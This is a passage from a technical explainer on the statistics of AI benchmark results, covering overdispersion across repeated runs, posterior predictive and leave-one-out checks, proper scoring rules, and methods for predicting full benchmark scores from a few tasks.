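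Scores can also vary less than the model predicts. If the five runs had scored 38, 38, 38, 39 and 37, the mean would be the same, but the variance would be only 0.5, and about 99.4% of replicated sets would have a larger variance. Scores vary this little when a system passes and fails nearly the same tasks every time.

In the programming results from Zhou and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 53.3% of its attempts. If every attempt had that chance of success, the model would pass about 4 of the 99 problems on all five runs (0.533⁵ is 4.3%), but it passed 43. Across the 16 AI models, forecasts that assumed a single success rate for each model missed the share of problems passed on all five runs by about 34 percentage points on average. Letting the success rate vary across problems according to a beta distribution reduced the average error to 1 point on the data used to fit the distribution.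 Both assumptions reproduce the average score, so checking only the average can't distinguish them.

### Overdispersion in AI benchmarks

In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, a 2026 workshop paper, Buran and Čadek looked for excess variation in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use software tools. They started with a model in which an agent's ability and a task's difficulty determine its chance of success, then replaced the binomial distribution with a beta-binomial one. The fit improved markedly on both benchmarks. The ranking of agents hardly changed (the correlation between the two versions was at least 0.995), but the standard methods substantially understated the uncertainty. The problem can therefore be ignored when only the ranking matters, but not when judging whether the top agent came first by luck.

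*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a similar comparison. Ten small or inexpensive language models tried to rediscover 95 known security flaws in open-source software. Each model made four passes over every flaw with background notes on the code and four without. In both versions of the statistical model, the chance p of finding a flaw depends on the strength of the scanner (a language model with or without notes) and the difficulty of the flaw. One version treats the number of successes in four passes as binomial, and the other treats it as beta-binomial with parameters κp and κ(1 − p).

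When κ is very large, the two distributions are nearly the same. When it is small, the four passes tend to succeed or fail together. With p = 1/2 and κ = 2, for example, all four passes succeed 20% of the time, compared with 6% for independent passes. (The paper's explanation of κ has this backwards, but its results are consistent with the formula.)

The comparison uses leave-one-out prediction. For each result yᵢ, the analyst takes the probability that the model would give it after learning from all the other results, written y₋ᵢ. The sum of the logarithms is the expected log predictive density, or ELPD:

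ELPD = Σ log p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ)

A higher value is better. A model that gives a left-out result twice the probability another model does scores log 2, or 0.69, higher on that result. The beta-binomial model scored −1,769 and the binomial one −1,924, a difference of 155 with a standard error of 21. This is strong evidence that repeated passes are not independent given the scanner's strength and the flaw's difficulty. The gain per forecast is modest. If each of the 1,900 combinations of scanner and flaw counts as one result, the typical probability given to the left-out result rose from about 36% to 39%.

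A model that gets the spread wrong can also lead analysts to see structure that isn't there. Simecek and colleagues tried adding a discrimination parameter for each flaw, as in item response theory. This raised the ELPD by 45 with the binomial distribution but lowered it by 6, about the size of the standard error, with the beta-binomial. Using only binomial models, they could have concluded that the flaws differ in discrimination, when the extra parameters may just have been fitting excess variation.

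The beta-binomial can hide structure in the same way. If one scanner is unusually good at finding a particular flaw, all its passes on that flaw will tend to succeed, and this will appear as overdispersion in a model with only one strength per scanner. The better fit shows that the simple binomial model is wrong, but not that κ measures unreliable behaviour. The two studies are not independent, because both come from AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding security flaws, and Buran and Čadek co-wrote both.

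### Near-duplicate prompts

Security benchmarks often contain many variations on one attack, and if one variation works on a system, the others often will too. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) examined four sets of adversarial prompts from Garak, an open-source tool for testing language models' security. Their statistical model measures how similar the prompts are, groups similar ones and gives each group a single success rate, treating the number of groups as unknown.

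The tests used two small language models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B, and ran each set of prompts 25 times. Statistical models that grouped similar prompts had 4–73% lower average error on held-out prompts than those that ignored similarity. Grouping also raised the expected log predictive density (ELPD), where higher values mean better predictions, by 20–450. The largest gains were on prompts about terminal control codes, where the ELPD for Mamba rose from −566 to −133 and the estimated success rate fell from 31% to 26%. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the effective number of prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6, so in the most extreme case 100 prompts carried about as much information as 18 independent ones.

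Better forecasts don't guarantee a reliable interval for the parameter. On a set of prompts that ask for endless repetition, two ways of measuring similarity gave Pythia 95% credible intervals of 64–69% and 70–76%. Both versions predicted held-out results much better than the models without groups, but their intervals don't overlap, so at least one must be too narrow or in the wrong place. The researchers also included every group in both the training data and the held-out data, so their test measures how well the method predicts more prompts of familiar kinds, not new kinds that an attacker might invent.

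### Leave-one-out checks in a study of AI scientists

ELPD only compares models with each other, so the top-ranked model can still be a bad one. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) collected more than 25,000 runs of AI agents on scientific tasks, such as identifying ions in a solution or working out a molecule's structure from its spectra. They fitted eight statistical models, which made different assumptions about how the language model, the software around it and the task affect success. Because of ELPD's limitation, they did a further check after using it to choose a model.

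The paper compares the winning statistical model's leave-one-out predictions with the observed success rate on each task. The two agree closely, with an R² above 0.95 (1 would be perfect agreement). This supports the model's estimates of which tasks are hard. The paper's conclusion that the choice of language model matters far more than the software around it depends on those estimates.

But the check was fairly easy to pass. When the researchers left out one agent's result on a task, other agents' results on the same task stayed in the data, so the model could still estimate the task's difficulty well. Leaving out whole tasks would have tested forecasts for new tasks. The check could also have missed overdispersion, because all eight models used a binomial distribution and the check compared averages, as in the first row of the table for the five runs. Overdispersion would affect forecasts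 of how often an agent succeeds several times in a row.

### Using the data twice

The most common criticism of posterior predictive checks is that they use the data twice. The analyst fits the model to the data and then checks whether the model can produce similar data. Fitting already makes the model's predictions more like the data, so even a bad model can pass.

In the five-run example, a check on the mean score could hardly ever fail. With a uniform prior, the posterior for θ would shift to match the observed mean, so the p-value would be close to one half whether the system passed 100, 190 or 225 of the 250 attempts.

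Moran and colleagues prove a similar result for a model that assumes normally distributed data with a known variance. They apply it to data from a Cauchy distribution, which has such heavy tails that the average doesn't converge as the analyst collects more data. If the summary is the mean, the p-value still approaches 0.5. More generally, they show that this happens when the summary rises and falls exactly with the parameter estimate. If the two are independent, the p-value behaves as it should. The variance of the five scores is only weakly related to the estimate of θ, which is why it could show that the binomial model was wrong.

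A p-value should ideally be uniformly distributed when the model is correct, so that it falls below 0.05 in 5% of cases, but posterior predictive p-values usually bunch around 0.5. Suppose a paper reports 60 of them, all between 0.32 and 0.66, and concludes that its model fits. If the p-values were uniform and independent, the chance of all 60 falling in that range would be about 1 in 10²⁸. Such tight bunching would suggest that the checks had little power to find a fault in the model.

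*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which develops a statistical model of decision-making and applies it to language models, uses a different check called simulation-based calibration. The analyst draws parameters from the prior, simulates data from them and tests whether the fitting software recovers them correctly. This can find errors in the software, but it doesn't compare the model with real data, so the binomial model for the five runs would pass.

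A very low p-value is easier to trust than a middling one. Xiao-Li Meng proved in 1994 that if the model and prior are right, a posterior predictive p-value falls below any level α with probability at most 2α. A p-value as low as the 0.0003 for the variance of the five scores would therefore occur at most 0.06% of the time.

Andrew Gelman, who helped develop these checks in the 1990s, doesn't think the bunching is necessarily a fault. In *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* (2014), he calls it "a feature not a bug" and asks whether a check is meant to reject models at a fixed rate or to explore how they fail. *Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values* (Gelman, 2013) gives one example where the low power is desirable, because a model with a vague prior can still predict well, and another where the check seems inappropriate. A related argument is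 that every statistical model is false, so a powerful enough test would reject them all.

This defence works well for an analyst who plots several summaries and looks for ways to improve the model. It works less well when a report cites a p-value of 0.4 as evidence that the model fits, because the reader can't tell whether the check could have failed. Plots don't fully solve this, because the bunching makes them hard to interpret too (Li and Huggins, 2022, *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*). The same problem applies to the predictive plot in the HiBayES software.

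### Calibrated p-values

One remedy is to find out which p-values the check would produce if the model were right. Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk (2005), in *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values*, simulate many data sets from the prior and the model, and run the whole check on each. The calibrated p-value is the share of simulated data sets with a p-value at or below the real one:

p_cal = P(p(Y) ≤ p(y))

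where Y is a data set simulated from the prior and the model. By construction, this share is uniformly distributed when the model and prior are right.

Hjort and colleagues show why this matters with an example from a widely used textbook. In 1882, Simon Newcomb made 66 measurements of the time light took to travel about 7.4 kilometres. The textbook checked whether the middle of the data was too asymmetric for a normal distribution, found a p-value of 0.26 and concluded that chance could easily explain the asymmetry. Hjort and colleagues calculate a more exact value of 0.208 and argue that nobody can tell whether it is surprising without knowing how the p-value would be distributed under the model. If nearly all p-values lay between 0.4 and 0.6, then 0.208 would be very surprising.

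Calibration requires a lot of computing. If one fit takes ten minutes, fitting 1,000 simulated data sets takes about a week on one machine. The calibrated p-value also depends heavily on the prior, even when the ordinary p-value doesn't, because the prior generates the simulated data. Hjort and colleagues consider this an advantage, since they want to test the prior and the model together. It is a drawback for an evaluator who chose a vague prior for convenience but doesn't believe that success rates of 1% and 80% are equally likely.

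A more basic problem is that calibration rescales the p-value without adding information. In the Cauchy example, Moran and colleagues show that the calibrated p-value is uniformly distributed whether the data are normal or Cauchy, so it still can't detect the fault. For the same reason, calibration wouldn't make the mean of the five scores a useful summary.

### Holding data out

Another remedy is to fit the model to part of the data and test it on the rest. The p-value becomes

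p = P(T(yʳᵉᵖ) ≥ T(yⁿᵉʷ) | yᵒᵇˢ, yⁿᵉʷ)

where yᵒᵇˢ is the data used for fitting and yⁿᵉʷ the data held out. Moran and colleagues prove that in large samples this p-value is uniform under a correct model, for summaries that are roughly normally distributed. They also tried it on a regression with 100 predictors and only 50 data points. When a loose prior let the regression fit the noise, the holdout check rejected it, while the ordinary check and two calibrated versions did not. A model of the topics in *New York Times* articles gave a similar result, with the holdout check finding overfitting that the ordinary check missed.

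Holdout checks have drawbacks too. They leave less data for fitting and for testing, and the result depends on which data the analyst holds out. In the five-run example, suppose the analyst fits the binomial model to the first three scores (30, 46 and 38) and tests it on the total of the last two (44 and 32). Both parts average 38, so the model passes. If the analyst instead holds out the 30 and the 32, the other three runs average nearly 43, and the p-value is below 0.0001. The model fails a two-sided test at the 5% level for four of the ten possible choices of two runs to hold out.

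More runs wouldn't help much. Li and Huggins, who developed the same check independently, show that a single split can keep missing a fault if the model gets the average of the summary right. For normally distributed data with the mean as the summary, the probability of rejecting the model in a large sample is

2Φ(−1.96/ρ)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and ρ is the true standard deviation divided by the one that the model assumes. In the five-run example, ρ is √(50/9.1), or about 2.3, so a single split would catch the binomial model only about 40% of the time, even with thousands of runs. If scores vary less than the model expects, the check is nearly useless. For a typical model in Zhou and colleagues' data, the variance between reruns is about a quarter of the binomial variance, which gives a rejection probability of about 0.01%. Moran and colleagues' check could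 always detect the Cauchy data in a large enough sample because a Cauchy distribution has infinite variance.

Li and Huggins propose dividing a large data set into many parts, doing a split check in each and testing the resulting p-values together. This divided check detects subtle faults more reliably as the data grow, while a single split is better for small data sets and gross errors. An evaluator with five runs has too few to divide and would do better to choose the variance as the summary from the start.

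Evaluators also have to decide whether to hold out runs, which tests the forecast for a rerun of the same tasks, or hold out tasks, which tests the forecast for new ones. A model can pass one test and fail the other. For example, a model that correctly records which of the 50 tasks the system always passes could predict reruns almost perfectly but be no help in predicting the result on a new task.

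### Leaving out one result at a time

Leave-one-out checks use almost all the data for each fit. For each result, the analyst fits the model to the others and calculates the fraction of the forecast distribution that lies below the left-out result. If the model is good, these fractions should be spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1.

When the ordinary check fits the binomial model to all five scores, only the 30 and the 46 lie outside the central 95% of the model's forecast. When the analyst instead forecasts each score from the other four, the 32 and the 44 also fall outside, and only the 38 stays inside.

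Refitting the model without each result in turn would take too long with thousands of results. Software usually fits the model once to all the results, then reweights the posterior draws to approximate the fit without each one. This approximation can fail when one result has a large influence, but a standard version includes a diagnostic for this.

The leave-one-out values also depend on one another, because each result is left out of its own forecast but used in all the others. Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, prove that this dependence matters in finite samples and that the model's complexity affects it. Standard tests for an even spread assume independence and reject wrong models too rarely. Tesso and Vehtari propose tests that allow for the dependence, including one for discrete data such as counts of passes. In their experiments, these tests had much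 more power than the standard ones and did at least as well as other methods designed for the problem.

Other researchers have tried to correct the p-value without leaving out any data. *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks* (2025) describes checks whose p-values are uniform at any sample size, apart from errors in computing the posterior. *Asymptotically well-calibrated Bayesian p-value using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic* (2025) proposes a p-value that becomes calibrated as the data grow. For most benchmark results, an analyst can start more simply, with ordinary checks on the spread of scores between runs, the share of tasks that always pass and the differences between groups of tasks. A model with one overall success rate has no parameters for any of these features, so fitting it to the data can't easily hide a mismatch in them.

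### Faults that benchmark data can't reveal

No predictive check can distinguish between two models that give the data the same probability. For example, one model might say that the system has an 80% chance of passing any task, and another that it always passes 80% of the tasks in the pool and always fails the rest. These models predict very different results for a rerun, as the earlier comparison of models A and B showed, but no summary or split of the data from a single run can tell them apart. That requires a second run.

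Rare failures cause a similar problem, because a system that fails once in 10,000 attempts and one that fails once in a million would both usually pass 1,000 test attempts in a row. A check on benchmark scores also can't show whether users will bring tasks that differ from those in the benchmark.

Predictive checks can also miss mistakes in marking. If an automated judge gives credit for the same wrong answers on every run, the scores will look consistent, and a model fitted to them can pass every check. In HoF-Bench, a language model decided whether each reported flaw matched a known one, and nobody had audited its decisions. Someone would have to read a sample of the reports to find out how often it was wrong.

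## How are predictions of benchmark outcomes scored, and how accurate are they?

A predictive check can show that a statistical model is wrong, but it doesn't measure how good the model's forecasts are. For that, analysts need many forecasts and a scoring rule, which turns each forecast and its outcome into a penalty.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Let q be the forecast probability of a pass, and let Y be 1 if the system passes and 0 if it fails. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is (q − Y)². The logarithmic score is the negative log of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, which is −ln q after a pass and −ln(1 − q) after a failure. Expected log predictive density, the measure used to compare models of HoF-Bench, is a sum of logarithmic scores with the sign reversed. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025),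 the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus, another such site, uses the logarithmic score.

Both scores are proper, meaning that forecasters get the lowest average penalty by stating their true probabilities. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well. (They treat scores as rewards, so in their version higher is better.)

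To see why the Brier score is proper, suppose the true chance of a pass is p. The penalty is (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p, so its average is

E[(q − Y)²] = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it. The other term is the squared difference between the forecast q and the true chance p, which is zero only when q = p. If the true chance is 75%, a forecaster who says 75% gets an average penalty of 0.1875, and one who says 95% gets 0.2275.

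For the logarithmic score, the average penalty is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the minimum is again at q = p.

Some reasonable-looking penalties are not proper. If the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, |q − Y|, forecasters can do better by exaggerating. When the true chance is 75%, a forecaster who honestly says 75% gets an average penalty of 0.375, but one who always says 100% gets only 0.25.

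The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for extreme forecasts. The Brier score never exceeds 1, but the logarithmic score is infinite if something happens that the forecaster called impossible. Using the standard pass@k estimate as a forecast risks an infinite score, because after ten failures in ten attempts it puts the chance of a later success at zero. The logarithmic score is also much better at detecting forecasts that understate the risk of rare failures. If a system fails once in 100 attempts on average, a forecast of one failure in 10,000 raises the average Brier score by only 1% compared with a forecast of one in 100, but it raises the average logarithmic score by 65%.

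Forecasters can also use the logarithmic score to assess predictions of a whole benchmark result. Model A passed 40 of its first 50 tasks, and the beta-binomial forecast gave a 9.9% chance of exactly 40 passes on the next 50. A binomial forecast with the pass rate fixed at 80% gives a 14.0% chance of the same result. If A does pass 40, the penalties are 2.31 for the beta-binomial and 1.97 for the binomial. If A passes only 30, they are 4.79 and 7.40. The overconfident binomial forecast receives a slightly smaller penalty when the result is close to its centre, but a much larger one when the result is far from it.

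The logarithmic score gives no credit for being close. A forecast that put most of its probability on 39 passes can get the same penalty as one that put most of it on 20, even if 39 is much closer to the actual result. The ranked probability score fixes this by taking the forecast's probability that A will pass at most k tasks, for every possible k, and adding up the Brier scores of those probabilities.

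### Why calibration is not enough

Forecasts are calibrated if events with a forecast probability of 75% happen about 75% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Analysts often measure this with the expected calibration error. They sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0–10%, 10–20% and so on, and calculate

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |q̄_b − ȳ_b|

where n_b is the number of forecasts in bin b, N is the total, q̄_b is the average forecast in the bin and ȳ_b is the share of passes.

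A forecaster can have a calibration error of zero without knowing anything about individual tasks. Suppose a system passes 48 of 50 easy tasks and 32 of 50 hard ones. Someone who says 80% for every task is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.160. Someone who says 96% for the easy tasks and 64% for the hard ones is also perfectly calibrated, but has a Brier score of 0.134. A third forecaster who says 90% and 70% is off by 6 points on both groups, but has a Brier score of 0.138, which is still much better than always saying 80%.

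When all the forecasts in each group are the same, the average Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier = ȳ(1 − ȳ) − Σ (n_b/N)(ȳ_b − ȳ)² + Σ (n_b/N)(q̄_b − ȳ_b)²

Here ȳ is the overall share of passes. For the third forecaster, the sum is 0.1600 − 0.0256 + 0.0036. The middle term is the resolution, which is large when the forecaster separates tasks with high pass rates from tasks with low ones. It is zero for a constant forecast, even a well-calibrated one. The last term measures miscalibration. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends this decomposition to proper scores in general.

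Real data on human learners show the same thing. *When Knowledge-Tracing Rankings Depend on Available History* (2026) compares ways of predicting whether people using the ASSISTments tutoring system will answer a question correctly. The test data contain 41,228 answers from 623 learners.

| Forecast | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate for every answer | 0.016 | 0.220 |
| Bayesian knowledge tracing, fixed settings | 0.123 | 0.219 |
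| Bayesian knowledge tracing, tuned settings | 0.028 | 0.202 |
| Logistic regression | 0.041 | 0.198 |
| Neural network | 0.013 | 0.180 |

The logistic regression had a clearly better Brier score than the base rate, despite having more than twice the calibration error. Bayesian knowledge tracing, a standard model of how learners acquire skills, ranked answers from likely wrong to likely right about as well with fixed settings as with tuned ones. But with fixed settings, its probabilities were so far off that it barely beat the base rate.

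The best achievable Brier score depends on what the forecaster knows. For someone who knows only that model A passes 80% of tasks, it is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. For someone who knows A's chance of passing each task, the only remaining source of error is the randomness in A's answers. Zhou and colleagues found that this randomness makes up 26% of the total variance for a typical model on programming problems, which would lower the best score to about 0.04. Most of the possible improvement therefore comes from knowing which tasks the model is likely to fail.

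### Testing forecasts on real results

All of these scores can be computed from just forecasts and real outcomes, whereas Bowyer and colleagues could test their intervals for a success rate only on simulated data. In *Prediction scoring of data-driven discoveries for reproducible research*, Smith, Zheng and Gelman, following Geisser and Billheimer, say that one advantage of predicting observable outcomes is that the predictions can be validated directly.

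An analyst can compare two studies by fitting a statistical model to part of the first study's data, then measuring its prediction error on the rest of that study and on the second study. Suppose forecasts fitted to March's benchmark results have a Brier score of 0.15 on held-out March tasks and 0.21 on April's tasks. Faults in the statistical model and ordinary chance would affect both months, so if the extra 0.06 is more than sampling noise, something about the tasks or the system has changed. The comparison depends on the statistical model, because one that ignores task length, for example, might miss a change that affects only long tasks.

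### The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition

AI Measurement Science (AIMS), a group at Stanford University, runs a contest in forecasting benchmark outcomes. The first round began in April 2026 and is described in AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Challenge is open* (2026). NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine learning conference, included the second round in its list of competitions for the year.

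In AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, each team submits a program that receives a description of an AI system and the text of an item, and returns the probability that the system answered correctly. The description covers the model, the software around it and the reasoning effort, so the same model in two different software setups counts as two systems. AIMS has already recorded the answers but never released them, and none of the items appear in the public training data. Programs may query commercial language models, but without web search.

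A program also gets to see a few outcomes for the system and benchmark in question. It makes forecasts after 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 revealed outcomes, and teams can write their own rule for choosing which outcomes to reveal. If Bₙ is the average Brier score after n outcomes, the final score is

0.1B₀ + 0.2B₁ + 0.2B₃ + 0.2B₇ + 0.2B₁₅ + 0.1B₃₁

This is the average height of the learning curve when each doubling of n + 1 counts as one step, so the first three outcomes matter as much as the 24 from the 8th to the 31st. A program that always answers 0.5 scores exactly 0.25. AIMS uses calibration error only as a diagnostic, which avoids rewarding programs for repeating a base rate.

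AIMS evaluates each submission on a fresh draw of up to 1,000 recorded responses. If the forecasts are around 70% and the responses are independent, the standard error of the score is about 0.006. Two entries that score 0.188 and 0.194 on different draws could easily be equally good.

Submissions closed in November 2026, and AIMS scheduled a manual review of the top entries from 1 December, before it confirms the final ranking.

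### A forecast from two counts

One entry uses nearly the same formula as the ten-task example at the start. In *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026) give each combination of system and benchmark a single unknown success rate. After s successes in n revealed outcomes, the forecast for every remaining item is

(2m + s)/(2 + n)

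where m is the mean of a beta prior that has the weight of two outcomes. If m is 0.6 and the system passes 8 of 10, the forecast is 0.77. If m is 0.5, the formula is Laplace's rule of succession.

The team estimated m from 17.7 million past responses, weighting each past benchmark equally. The program stores separate means for 301 models and uses an overall mean of 0.507 for any others. It ignores the item text. In the competition it scored 0.188, 24.6% below the score for always predicting 0.5.

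Ergun and colleagues also tested the method on a public panel of 79 combinations of system and benchmark. They repeated the test with eight random choices of which outcomes to reveal.

| Outcomes revealed | Brier score | Expected if success rates are spread evenly | Logarithmic score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.253 | 0.250 | 0.699 | 0.241 |
| 1 | 0.223 | 0.222 | 0.638 | 0.198 |
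| 3 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.586 | 0.146 |
| 7 | 0.187 | 0.185 | 0.553 | 0.110 |
| 15 | 0.178 | 0.176 | 0.530 | 0.080 |
| 31 | 0.174 | 0.172 | 0.518 | 0.061 |

The third column shows the rule of succession's expected Brier score if success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The unavoidable term θ(1 − θ) then averages 1/6, and uncertainty about the rate adds 1/(n + 2) of that, so the expected score is (1/6)(1 + 1/(n + 2)). The observed scores are within 0.003 of this at every stage. Revealing more than 31 outcomes would hardly help, because the expected score would fall only to 0.167 even with unlimited outcomes. A program needs to give different items different forecasts to do much better.

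All items in a benchmark get the same forecast, so they all fall in one bin, and the calibration error is the distance between the forecast and the share of held-back items that the system passed. After 31 outcomes, the forecast pass rate was off by 6.1 percentage points on average.

Replacing the prior means fitted to 17.7 million responses with 0.5 made almost no difference to the score. Over all six stages, the score was 0.2003 with the fitted means and 0.1996 with 0.5 (lower is better). With no outcomes revealed, the fitted means scored 0.253, slightly worse than the 0.250 from always predicting 0.5.

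This is weaker evidence against using past data than it looks. To keep the test fair, the team left out past results from the same family of benchmarks. For 46 of the 79 combinations, this left too little data on the model, so the method used the overall mean, which made the fitted prior almost the same as the constant. But the means for particular models can't have helped much either, or the score with no outcomes would have been below 0.250. A model's average over other benchmarks predicts its result on a new one poorly if the benchmarks differ a lot in difficulty, and in some of them a positive outcome means that an attack on the model succeeded.

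Giving the prior more weight made the forecasts worse. Raising its weight from two outcomes to 32 increased the overall score from 0.200 to 0.229. With a weight of two, the prior mean made almost no difference after 31 outcomes, when means from 0.1 to 0.9 all gave Brier scores between 0.174 and 0.175. These comparisons don't test the kind of prior that Hariri and colleagues suggest, which would use an older version's results on the same benchmark.

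Ergun and colleagues chose the method's settings using the same public panel they scored it on, so those scores may slightly overstate its accuracy. The competition score comes from a single run. They didn't test how often the method's intervals contain the true outcome.

### Predicting a full score from a tenth of the tasks

*HSPR*, published in October 2026, describes a method that does distinguish between tasks. It predicts a software agent's full score after running the agent on about 10% of the tasks, and the experiments use four sets of tasks from the SWE-bench family. The method already has the results of earlier agents on every task, and works as follows:

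1. Fit a model of the tasks to the earlier agents' results. The log-odds that an agent passes a task are b + aθ + v·u. As in item response theory, θ is the agent's ability, b reflects how easy the task is and a how strongly success depends on ability. The term v·u allows an agent to be unusually good or bad at certain kinds of task.
2. Group the tasks that have identical records, meaning that exactly the same earlier agents passed them. Give the new agent an uncertain success rate for each group, with a beta distribution centred on the probability from step 1.
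3. Run the new agent on one task, update its ability and the group's success rate, and choose the next task. Repeat until the budget runs out.
4. Simulate the number of passes among the tasks not yet run, add the passes already seen, and take the median total, in some cases with a small adjustment.

The median is the right choice because it minimizes the expected absolute error, which is how the paper measures accuracy.

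The number of future passes in a group with U unseen tasks follows a beta-binomial distribution, as it did for the next ten tasks. Suppose a group has eight tasks, each with a 30% chance of a pass, and the beta distribution has the weight of 4.8 outcomes. If the agent passes the first task it tries, the group's expected success rate rises to 42%. With the agent's ability held fixed, the expected number of passes on the other seven tasks rises from 2.1 to 2.9. The standard deviation is 1.8, compared with 1.3 if the seven results were independent. The new agent can still pass some tasks and fail others that have identical records, and copying one result to the whole group would miss those differences.

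The experiments covered 133 agent configurations. The table compares *HSPR*'s average absolute error with that of a plain average over random tasks. It also gives the largest error for any agent, averaged over repeated trials.

| Task set | Tasks run | Average error, random tasks | Average error, *HSPR* | Largest error, random tasks | Largest error, *HSPR* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | 30 of 300 | 6.6 points | 1.9 | 19.3 | 5.7 |
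| SWE-bench Verified | 50 of 500 | 5.5 | 1.9 | 15.5 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Full | 229 of 2,294 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 73 of 730 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 10.2 | 4.6 |

The error of a plain average shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, and faster as the sample approaches the whole set. To match *HSPR*'s average error, an evaluator who picked tasks at random would need about 170 Lite tasks instead of 30, and about 200 Pro tasks instead of 73.

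Most of the gain comes from choosing tasks in response to the agent's own results. Choosing tasks at random, with the rest of the method unchanged, raised the average error over the four sets from 1.7 to 3.1 points. Removing the uncertain group rates raised the error only to 1.8, and the 95% interval for that difference includes zero. The groups helped most on SWE-bench Full, where 2,294 tasks formed only about 276 groups.

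A method can also rank agents well and still predict their scores badly. One competing approach runs the tasks that about half of the earlier agents passed. On Pro it ranked the agents almost correctly, but its raw average was off by 22.8 points because those tasks are not typical of the set.

### Choosing tasks to predict the score or to measure ability

*HSPR* has two rules for choosing the next task, one aimed at an observable and the other at parameters. One rule picks the task whose result should most reduce uncertainty about the full score S. If Y is the result of the next task, the expected reduction in the variance of S is

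Cov(S, Y)²/Var(Y)

The other rule applies the same formula to the agent's hidden ability, θ, and its strengths on particular kinds of task, u. The two rules can lead to different choices of task, because a task from a large group helps predict many unseen results. It may therefore be very useful for predicting the score even if it provides little information about general ability.

Before testing on new agents, the researchers used data from earlier agents to choose between the score rule and the ability rule, separately for each of 16 combinations of task set and test group. They chose the score rule 13 times and the ability rule three times. This favours targeting the observable score, but the count doesn't measure how much accuracy the choice gained. ATLAS, a competing method that chooses tasks to measure ability, was slightly more accurate than *HSPR* on Verified (an error of 1.86 points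 against 1.92) and much less accurate on Pro (7.7 against 2.1). ATLAS also converts ability into a score differently, so the rule for choosing tasks may not explain the gap on Pro.

### Do the intervals hold?

*HSPR* produces a full probability distribution for the score, which an evaluator could easily turn into a prediction interval. But *HSPR* tests only the accuracy of single-number predictions and rankings. The 95% intervals in the paper describe differences between methods, not the range in which an agent's score should fall. An average error of 1.9 points doesn't show whether a 95% prediction interval would contain the score 95% of the time or 70%. An evaluator could check this, because the full scores of all 133 configurations are known.

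Some methods provide tested or guaranteed intervals, such as the very wide conformal intervals in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) combines past results with a careful choice of questions, and corrects for that choice so that its confidence intervals for full-benchmark accuracy have the right coverage in large samples. On two collections of benchmarks, these intervals were as narrow as those from random sampling with up to five times as many questions.

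That advantage may depend on having many past results. In the *HSPR* experiments, an adapted version of Wu and colleagues' method was no better than random sampling on Lite and clearly worse on Pro, where it had only 10 or 11 earlier agents to learn from. The adaptation also lost the original method's coverage guarantee.

### Models unlike the earlier ones

*HSPR*'s tests kept each new agent's results out of the fitting, but earlier agents could share the new agent's underlying language model or software. A new frontier model may be much less like earlier models. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks to see how much this matters. They had full results from at least 84 models on each benchmark, and gave each method a new model's answers to only 50 items.

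In one experiment, the methods were fitted to a random 75% of the models and used to predict the scores of the rest. In the other, they were fitted to the weaker half of the models and used to predict the scores of the top 30%. Each experiment was repeated 100 times.

| Method, with 50 items | Average error, similar models | Average error, stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of random items | 4.8 points | 4.6 points |
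| Regression on random items | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 such regressions | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Item response theory (GP-IRT) | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Corrected average (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

A simple regression on random items beat nearly all the more elaborate methods for models similar to those it learned from, but for stronger models its error was about three times that of a plain average. More data hardly helped the regression, which was still off by 11.1 points with 200 items, while the plain average was off by 2.0. This type of regression pulls its predictions towards the average of the models it learned from, so it can badly underestimate a model that is better than all of them.

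The corrected average, AIPW, was the only method that beat the plain average overall in both experiments. It starts from the new model's score on the sampled items and uses predictions from other models only to correct for the sample being easier or harder than the full benchmark. Suppose a model passes 60% of 50 items sampled from a benchmark of 1,000. Its predicted pass rate is 70% on those items and 65% on the rest, which suggests that the sample was slightly easy. AIPW multiplies the 5-point difference by 0.95, the share of items not sampled, and lowers the estimate by the result, from 60% to 55.25%. If the predictions for the new model are too low by the same amount on every item, the error cancels out.

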